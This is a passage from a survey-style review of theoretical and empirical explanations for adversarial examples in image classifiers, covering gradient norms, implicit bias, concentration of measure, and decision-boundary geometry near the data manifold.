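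Their argument rests on the same three facts. Suppose the output is at most a in size and the gradient has length at least C. They show that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so its length stays at least 2C/3 there. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero. Most of the proof is spent bounding how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. They use Fourier analysis to split the layer into small blocks that act separately, then bound each block.

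The improvement requires conditions that Daniely's proof did not. The number of layers must be fixed, and the number of channels cannot increase too much from one layer to the next. The activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants. Each layer, including the input, must have at least a constant times log P channels, where P is the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels however many pixels it has, so the theorem does not cover large photographs.

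### Gradients before and after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied gradient size at initialisation in networks closer to those used in practice. They assumed the usual starting weights for ReLU networks, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. In fully connected and convolutional networks, the L2 norm of each class score's gradient then depends on neither the input dimension d nor the layout of the connections. Adding connections creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along each path are smaller, and the two effects cancel. Each coordinate of the gradient shrinks only as 1/√d, so vulnerability to L∞ attacks grows as √d.

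Starting with smaller weights would shrink these gradients, but it would also weaken the signal from layer to layer so much that a deep network could not train. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the design of almost all current architectures makes them vulnerable at initialisation. Their theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

The vulnerability of trained networks also grew with image size on photographs with real high-resolution detail, not just on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. This test used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Gradients on test images kept growing after the training loss had reached its minimum. Training past that point still improved test accuracy, but stopping earlier left the networks less vulnerable.

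Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks. They rescaled MNIST digits to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1, and trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. These perturbations are not much longer than those the theorem gives for random weights.

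Even if random and trained networks have adversarial examples at similar distances, the causes may differ. Random networks are fragile because their weights are unrelated to the input, which keeps the output small. Training relates the weights to the input, and could in principle remove this weakness by aligning them with the classes, as in Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain as close to linear as random ones.

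### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Gradient descent reaches only some of the many weight settings that fit the training examples. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because no term in the loss specifies it. They have mostly used it to explain why large networks do well on new data, but it can also explain why training produces fragile networks.

For two-layer ReLU networks, theorists have a fairly precise description of the preference. It applies to gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and to the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss. Let each label yᵢ be +1 or −1. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, its weights θ keep growing but their direction settles. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

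minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Gradient flow tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. First-order conditions guarantee only that no infinitesimal change improves the solution, so it may not be the best one.

For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which gives the greatest resistance to L2 perturbations. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed that in a network with hidden units, solving the problem can conflict with resisting perturbations.

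### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and fall into 100 tight clusters, 50 labelled +1 and 50 labelled −1. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ are at right angles to each other, and each has length √d = 100. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so the classes are well separated.

A resistant network can keep the clusters separate by using one ReLU unit per cluster, with weights 2μⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each unit adds to the score if its cluster is positive and subtracts from it if the cluster is negative. At a centre, the matching unit's input is 2 − 1 = 1 and every other unit's input is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the score is correctly +1 or −1. Each weight vector has length 0.02, so no perturbation shorter than 50 can switch the matching unit off or any other unit on.

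Another classifier uses the single weight vector w = (1/d)·Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, which is proportional to the average of the centres after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. It also gives a score of +1 or −1 at every centre. Suppose an attacker starts at a centre and moves the input by 1 along each of the 100 centre directions, each time towards the wrong answer. Each move changes the score by only 0.01, but together they change it by 1 and bring it to zero. The perturbation has length √100 = 10, a fifth of what the separating network withstands. With k clusters, its length is √(d/k), so the averaging classifier becomes less robust as the number of clusters grows.

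Vardi and colleagues used a similar construction to show why minimising the weights favours fragile networks. Halving the separating network's weights to μⱼ/d and removing its biases doesn't change the scores at the centres, because the matching unit still receives 1 and every other unit receives exactly 0. The smaller weights make this network the better solution to the minimisation problem, but every other unit is now at the point where it switches on. Moving a positive input by 2 towards each of the 50 negative centres, a perturbation of length 14, makes each negative unit output 0.02. These outputs add up to 1 and cancel the score. In their own example, which has as many perpendicular inputs as dimensions, a perturbation of length 2√2 turns a score of +1 into −1 however large d is. The network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2.

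### What the training theorems prove

Vardi and colleagues proved that small perturbations can fool a network trained by gradient flow whenever it fits nearly perpendicular training examples, provided there are not too many examples and each class has a fair share. If m examples have length √d, one perturbation of length about √(d/m), with its sign reversed for the negative class, changes how the network classifies all of them. A different network can classify the same examples and withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights.

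The theorem's main limitations are that it covers the training examples rather than new ones and that it allows only about √d examples if the inputs are random. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets by training networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest, which included at least 92% of the examples. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

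Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The training set may then be much larger than d, and the conclusion applies to new examples. They proved three things about this setting:

- a two-layer network exists that classifies almost all new examples correctly and withstands any perturbation up to √d/8;
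- gradient flow, once the training loss is low enough, also leads to a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly;
- a perturbation of length about √(d/k) flips that trained network's answer on almost all new examples.

Frei and colleagues showed that the trained network, though not linear, is sensitive near each input to all k cluster directions, much like the averaging classifier. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is resistant when the clusters are tight, so the data alone do not explain the vulnerability. Making the network larger does not help, although other theorems suggest that resistance requires many weights.

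The harmful direction is Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, which depends only on the cluster centres and their labels. Two networks with different widths and starting weights therefore share it, so a perturbation made for one also fools the other. In this setting, the same direction explains both why adversarial perturbations exist and why they transfer. It also explains the networks' accuracy, because the sign of its dot product with an input gives the correct label for almost all new examples.

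*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the learned weights more explicitly. In its simplified setting, gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted average of the useful features in the data. The paper argues that this averaging is a key factor in the fragility of deep networks in general, though its proof covers only that setting.

Deep networks remain the largest gap. The results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues apply to networks with one hidden layer, whereas image classifiers often have dozens. The results also describe the limit of endless training. To approach that limit, Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate steadily until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than the loss at which ordinary training stops.

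The assumptions about the data are demanding too. For images of CIFAR-10's size (d = 3,072), Frei and colleagues' conditions allow at most nine clusters with perpendicular centres, even if the images in each cluster differ from its centre by only about one colour step per value. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the photographs within each class differ far more than that.

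## High-dimensional geometry: why a small set of errors lies close to most inputs

Some theorems apply to every classifier, not just to random or gradient-trained networks, provided that the inputs are distributed in a certain way. They rely on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every input can be close to an error even when errors are very rare.

### Why rare errors can be close

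The unit sphere in d dimensions consists of all lists of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each square is 1/d on average, so one coordinate of a random point is typically around 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d = 500. If we call any direction north, a random point's height above the equator almost exactly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. In 500 dimensions, 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator. In three dimensions, a band of the same width holds only 9% of the surface.

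If we expand the southern hemisphere to include every point within a distance of 0.1 from it, the share of the sphere it covers rises from 50% to 55% in three dimensions, and to about 99% in 500 dimensions. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set of moderate probability.

The shape of the set doesn't matter, because the hemisphere is the hardest case. By the classical isoperimetric inequality, a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. A similar result holds on the sphere for caps. A cap is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, such as a hemisphere or the region around the North Pole. Among all sets that cover the same share of the sphere, a cap grows the least when expanded by a fixed distance. So for a given total probability, a classifier's errors are farthest from the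 other points when they form a cap, and closer when they are scattered or stretched out.

The distance to a cap is easy to work out. Let z be the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. The cap then begins at a height of z/√d, and since a typical point lies near the equator, its distance from the nearest error is at most about z/√d. For d = 500:

- an error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33 and a distance of 0.10;
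- an error rate of one in a million gives z = 4.75 and a distance of 0.21.

Both distances are small compared with the distance between two random points on this sphere, which is about 1.41. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. In three dimensions, by contrast, a cap covering 1% of the sphere is a small disc around the pole, and its edge is 1.37 from the equator along the surface.

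### Two spheres that networks learn almost perfectly

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether trained networks behave this way. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. Measuring the input's distance from the centre solves the task perfectly.

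They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a form of projected gradient descent that keeps each perturbed point on its own sphere, so the point stays within the data distribution and its correct label cannot change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. No classifier with an error rate of around one in ten million, which may have been the network's true rate, could have an average distance to the nearest error much above 0.23.

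A wider comparison covered 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors that its error rate could be estimated, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. These networks were therefore about as robust as their error rates allowed, and a different architecture could have made them more robust only by making fewer errors.

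High dimension alone did not make the task impossible. One of the three designs squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. Gilmer and colleagues achieved this with unlimited training data, leaving no adversarial examples. With a million training examples, more than half of the coefficients fell outside the range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. Its output is a sum over all 500 directions, so the effects of the bad coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the directions with the worst coefficients.

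Training did not reliably preserve a perfect solution either. When the network started from one, further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and errors that random sampling almost never finds barely affect it.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

Many distributions besides the sphere have this property. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any concentrated distribution. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of inputs. Concentration implies that at least half of all inputs lie close to an error. Applying concentration again, this time to that half, shows that nearly all inputs lie at most a little further from an error. For a large family of distributions, including lists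 of n independent values, an attacker needs to change only about √n of the values. The theorem requires the classifier to make some errors and the data to be concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether image data is concentrated.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes d random numbers from a bell curve, called latent variables, and turns them into a picture. Smooth here means that moving the latent variables by some distance changes the picture by at most L times that distance. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

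1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator is scaled so that images have the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is 20% of the average image length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

They also proved that perturbations can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the share of images guaranteed to have a perturbation that changes both answers is only 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. The classifiers need not have similar weights or gradients, because the shape of the data makes the perturbation possible.

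Unlike the theorem about concentrated distributions, this one also applies to a classifier that makes no errors. The generator could also produce the perturbed picture, so if the classifier is perfect, the picture belongs to another class. The theorem then shows that the classes lie close together, which would make the task hard for people too. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that either small changes can fool people, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many latent variables.

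In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the inputs fill a cube, with each of n pixel values between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that no class is packed too densely: its probability density never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, then the share of that class that it misclassifies or that has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε is at least

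1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version corrects a slip in the published formula. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3% for any n. In a cube with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison. For the L∞ norm, which most experiments use, the theorem guarantees very little at realistic perturbation sizes. Shafahi and colleagues found sets showing that a general bound for this norm cannot be much better.

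If the images occupy a thin region of the cube, U can grow exponentially with n and cancel the other factor. To show this, they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness, measured as an L2 distance, then grows by exactly the factor b, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary training still produced more fragile networks on the larger digits, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained networks followed the rule, withstanding perturbations twice as large in L2 distance each time the image width doubled.

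Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets of nearly equal dimension. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 input values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to the CIFAR-10 photographs being more varied and therefore less densely packed.

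### Errors in random noise

Choosing a distribution whose shape is known lets us apply the same geometry to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made noisy copies of individual photographs by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The copies of one photograph follow a known distribution, whatever the distribution of natural photographs, so an isoperimetric inequality applies to them. If the network misclassifies a share p of the copies, and a share p of a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, then at least half of the copies lie within zσ of an error. The median distance to an error is exactly zσ when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary.

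With a flat boundary, the clean photograph is also exactly zσ from its nearest error. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, while the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. A modest error rate under heavy noise therefore implies that a much smaller adversarial perturbation exists.

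Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which each network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what it would be if the decision boundary were flat. Around one ImageNet photograph, with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found a different error only 0.024 away, so the flat-boundary estimate can be badly wrong for a single image.

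Adversarial training raised the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 mostly by lowering the error rate in noise, and training on noisy images also moderately improved robustness to attack. This noise was many times longer than the adversarial perturbations, whereas the noise that had barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues was not. The link between noise and attack robustness did not hold for Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network, whose decision boundary is far from flat. That network withstood attacks better but did no better in noise.

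These results make adversarial examples less surprising, given how networks perform on noisy images, but they don't explain the error rate on those images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Whether real images fit the assumptions

People recognise photographs despite small perturbations. If a theorem implies that such perturbations can fool every classifier, photographs must violate at least one of its assumptions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) identifies which assumptions they would have to violate.

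Pal et al. proved that a classifier can resist perturbations of length ε only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its examples fit into a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. (They call this property concentration, but it is different from concentration of measure and works against it.) To be safe, an example must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions very little of a region's volume lies that deep. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, reducing a ball's radius by 1% leaves less than a ten-trillionth of its volume. A class with many safe examples must therefore have them packed into a tiny fraction of its region's volume.

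Localisation alone does not ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. If their regions are also more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be robust by giving each region's label to every point within ε of it. Pal and colleagues constructed an example on the sphere where one class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with a density that grows without limit towards that point, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the density has no maximum, the bound from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here. A flat boundary between the classes is robust, since moving points by 0.01 can carry only about a tenth of the first class across it, whatever the dimension.

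Several groups have tried to measure how much concentration real images show. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that holds 1% of MNIST digits but lies far from the rest. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the far end, and the average digit was 6.59 from the resulting set in L2 distance. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. Networks on the two spheres came close to the largest average distance possible at their error rate, but the MNIST network fell far short of it.

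*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this search into a general method. It looks for a set that contains a fixed share of the images and, when expanded by ε, takes in as few others as possible. A classifier that made all its errors inside such a set would be robust on everything outside the expansion. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans searched among sets bounded by a single flat cut and found ones whose expansions took in far fewer other images. For CIFAR-10 at the standard maximum perturbation of 8/255, this raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. No model in Bunzel's survey came near that limit. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of fragility on these benchmarks.

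*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the estimate ignores the labels. The best flat cut may separate off a region containing images of every class, where a trained classifier is unlikely to make its errors. The realistic limit could be lower than 93%, but the label-free estimate still shows that the distribution of the images does not force networks to be as fragile as they are.

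Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how smooth it was. Given that smoothness, their theorem implies that a perturbation of at most 10% of an image's length as a vector is enough to fool a classifier on the most fragile quarter of the images. In their tests, 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary Wide ResNet and 0.2% an adversarially trained one. When they restricted the attack to pictures that the generator could produce, the figures rose to 0.59% and 0.83%. Most of the ordinary network's fragility therefore involved changes that produced pictures outside the generator's range, which a theorem about that range does not explain.

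Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, saw a similar pattern in a controlled visual task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to the data manifold, the thin region that contains the natural inputs, removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were on images that people would also find difficult.

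### The same images at rising resolution

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The content stayed the same, while the number of inputs ranged from 12,288 at the smallest size to 480,000 at the largest. The study used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with AI-generated pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

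They first checked whether the classes are localised. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. A larger λ means a smaller box, and e^(−λ) is the average width of its sides (the geometric mean), where the full range of a pixel is 1. A reliable volume needs more images than dimensions, so they made at least 30,000 altered copies per class and kept to sizes between 32 and 96 pixels. The average λ rose with resolution in every dataset:

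| Dataset | λ at 32 pixels | λ at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the average side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The altered copies are not a true sample of the class, so the exact values are uncertain, but the conclusion does not depend on them. With classes this dense, the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless the perturbation's mean squared size per colour value exceeds roughly λ/π. Even for λ = 0.80, this threshold is about 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half its full range. In most cases, the attacks in this study needed mean squared changes of about 0.0001 or less.

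Localisation makes robust classifiers possible in principle, but the trained networks were not robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering every combination of dataset, resolution, four architectures and four training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two that first clean the image by JPEG compression or denoising. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent, adjusted to find the smallest successful change, and recorded the size of change needed to fool the network on 90% of the images. The table gives this size for the most robust network in each case, converted to a typical change per colour value on the 0–255 scale.

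| Pixels a side | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.46 |

The required change, measured as a mean square, fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 22 for ResynthDB. Part of the VegSeed drop comes from a change of architecture, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases but did not stop the decline.

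"Easier to fool" refers to the change per pixel. The total L2 length of the perturbation grew between the smallest and largest images, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30, for example, but more slowly than the images did. If added resolution had no effect on robustness, as with the best classifiers for digits made of copied pixels, the change per pixel would have stayed constant. If the total length had stayed constant, the mean squared change per pixel would have fallen 39-fold, matching the growth in the number of inputs. The most robust networks fell between these two cases.

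The study also covers targeted attacks. If every class occupies at least a share V of the cube, concentration limits the extra distance needed to reach a chosen class to about √(ln(1/V)/π), regardless of dimension. For V = 1/1,000 that is about 1.5. This extra distance should become negligible relative to the size of the image as resolution rises. In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack on VegSeed fell from 3.8 times that for an untargeted attack at 64 pixels to 2.3 times at 400. For ResynthDB the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. The proof assumes the same limit on density that the localisation measurements contradict, so even the VegSeed result is weak evidence that concentration is the cause.

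Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether fragility grows with resolution because of high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the properties of neural networks. The proofs for random weights offer one explanation based on the networks. If the step length stayed constant, as in those proofs, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. For ordinarily trained networks, the measured fall ranged from 6.5-fold to 28-fold on Food-30, depending on the architecture, and was about 130-fold for a ResNet-50 on ResynthDB. ResNet-50 lost far more robustness on ResynthDB than on Food-30, so the number of inputs and the design of the network cannot fully explain the loss.

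## Decision boundaries that run close to the data

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, because moving the camera or changing the light alters thousands of pixel values together. They therefore lie in a thin region of pixel space called the data manifold. Training corrects a network's answers only at examples in this region. Elsewhere the decision boundary can run anywhere without raising the training loss, and according to several explanations of adversarial examples, it runs very close to the data.

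### How a boundary can tilt

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x and y, but y is 0 in all natural data. One class has x between −3 and −1, and the other has x between 1 and 3. A linear classifier computes the score x·cos θ + y·sin θ and picks a class by its sign. At θ = 0 the boundary is the y-axis, and the point (2, 0) is at distance 2 from it. At θ = 89° the boundary is tilted only 1° from the x-axis, where all the natural data lie. Every natural input keeps its label, because its score is only multiplied by cos θ, which is still positive. But the point (2, 0) is now only 2·cos 89° ≈ 0.035 from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is almost perpendicular to the x-axis, so it moves the point towards inputs that never occur naturally.

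Gradient descent alone does not undo this tilt, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on y is proportional to y, which is always 0. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it.

Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so they also worked out what a tilt costs when the second direction has a small variance v. If the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 along the first direction, tilting the classifier from θ₁ to θ₂ changes its answer on a share

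(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

of the inputs. For v = 10⁻⁶, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the answers and reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. Tilting further, to 89°, changes 1.8% of the answers and reduces the distance to less than a fiftieth.

They measured tilt as the angle δ between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to cos δ. They trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, and δ rose from 4° at the strongest to 83° at the weakest.

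Test error was lowest at an intermediate regularisation strength. With weaker regularisation, the classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly, made more errors on new ones, and relied increasingly on directions in which the digits vary little. Its adversarial perturbations changed from visible strokes to faint, high-frequency noise like the noise that fools deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that overfitting causes a non-linear form of boundary tilting in deep networks.

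The evidence for tilting seems stronger than the evidence that overfitting causes it. In the same study, rescaling each pixel before training lowered the test error to 1.2%, yet δ was about 86°. A classifier can therefore be strongly tilted and still do well on new images. The proofs for untrained networks also count against overfitting.

### Many directions off the manifold

One direction in which the data barely vary is enough for the boundary to tilt, and images have thousands. The codimension of a manifold is the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that high codimension is a key source of vulnerability. To resist perturbations of length ε, a classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube extends in every input dimension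 even when the manifold has few dimensions.

If the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, balls around the training examples can cover the whole sheet but little of the tube around it. When the examples form a grid just fine enough for balls of radius ε to cover the sheet, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube, or about 0.1% for d = 3,072. Adversarial training checks perturbations only inside such balls, so robustness there does not guarantee robustness in the rest of the tube.

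A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs fewer examples than a learner guaranteed to be right only inside balls around the training examples. Pushing an input straight off a flat sheet of data moves it further from all the nearby examples on that sheet, so their order by distance barely changes. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the learner can need at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier for the same robustness, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20. The comparison assumes worst-case behaviour from the learner outside the balls, and a real network may do better.

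Their experiments varied the codimension while keeping the task the same. One dataset consists of two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, plus extra coordinates that are always zero. No perturbation shorter than 1 can move a data point across a boundary halfway between the circles, however many coordinates there are. But ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. On a second dataset of two parallel planes, attacks also fooled adversarially trained networks with perturbations no larger than those allowed in training, while the nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on the same inputs.

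If networks are vulnerable mainly off the data manifold, adversarial perturbations should point away from it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the share of one-step perturbations on the circles that were within 10° of perpendicular to the data. The last column gives the share expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Measured share | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
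| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

In high codimension, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the data, so the last two rows provide little evidence about how the network formed its boundary. The result at codimension 1 is far from chance, but there the perpendicular direction also leads straight to the other circle, so an attack on any sensible classifier would follow it. Adding coordinates that carry no information reduced robustness, which is stronger evidence for the codimension argument.

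### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training might bring the decision boundary close to the data. It compares the boundary to a thin metal sheet that training bends with many small hammer blows. In the first phase, which is usually fast, blows from both sides push the sheet towards the data manifold until it lies close against it. In the slower second phase, training makes shallow dimples in the sheet so that each example is on the correct side.

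If the network's score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples in the boundary are enough to separate neighbouring examples of opposite classes with high confidence. The same steepness means that an attacker can push an image across the boundary by moving it only a short way off the manifold. A perturbation in such a direction need not resemble the target class, which would explain why a change that makes the network classify a cat as guacamole does not look green.

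Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when they trained a two-layer network on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But this distance was already small before training, as the proofs for random weights imply, so clinging cannot explain most of the boundary's closeness to the images.

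To test the direction of perturbations, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Using L2 attacks, they divided the length of an ordinary adversarial perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. They also measured how many times as far such an attack had to go when it could move only along the manifold. If the manifold were a random slice of the input space, both ratios would be about √(n/k), where n is the number of inputs and k is the length of the code. Fawzi and colleagues derived this rule for the second ratio when the boundary is nearly flat.

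| Dataset | k and n | Perturbation length ÷ part along manifold | Extra distance along manifold | Random slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 6.5 |

Attacks confined to directions off the manifold needed at most 3% more distance than unrestricted ones, so the perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as the model predicts. But only the CIFAR-10 values exceed those for a random slice, and not by much. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge the low value for MNIST and suggest that the cause is that a linear classifier can already separate the digits. A boundary unrelated to the manifold would fit the measurements about as well as one that stays close to it.

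Under the model, if adversarial training deepens the dimples, the distance to the boundary off the manifold grows while the distance along the manifold stays about the same. The shortest path across the boundary then runs more along the manifold, so perturbations should look more like the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) made a similar prediction from boundary tilting, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. The paper found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the image manifold, and closer still when training used a stronger attack.

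Transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network also fools another, is harder to explain. Shamir and colleagues call it their main open problem and hope that the manifold's shape, which all the networks share, will help. But a shared manifold does not by itself explain why networks share weaknesses. They estimate that 2,944 perpendicular directions lead off the CIFAR-10 manifold, so two networks could both have decision boundaries close to the data while their outputs change steeply in different directions.

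### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Salvatore and colleagues also object to explanations based on leaving the manifold because some adversarial examples stay on it. Gilmer and colleagues had found such errors on their artificial spheres. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for them in images.

They first built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. For each ordinary adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that these transformations could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. For a given letter and font, the manifold has only six dimensions out of 784, so most random perturbations would also leave it at nearly a right angle.

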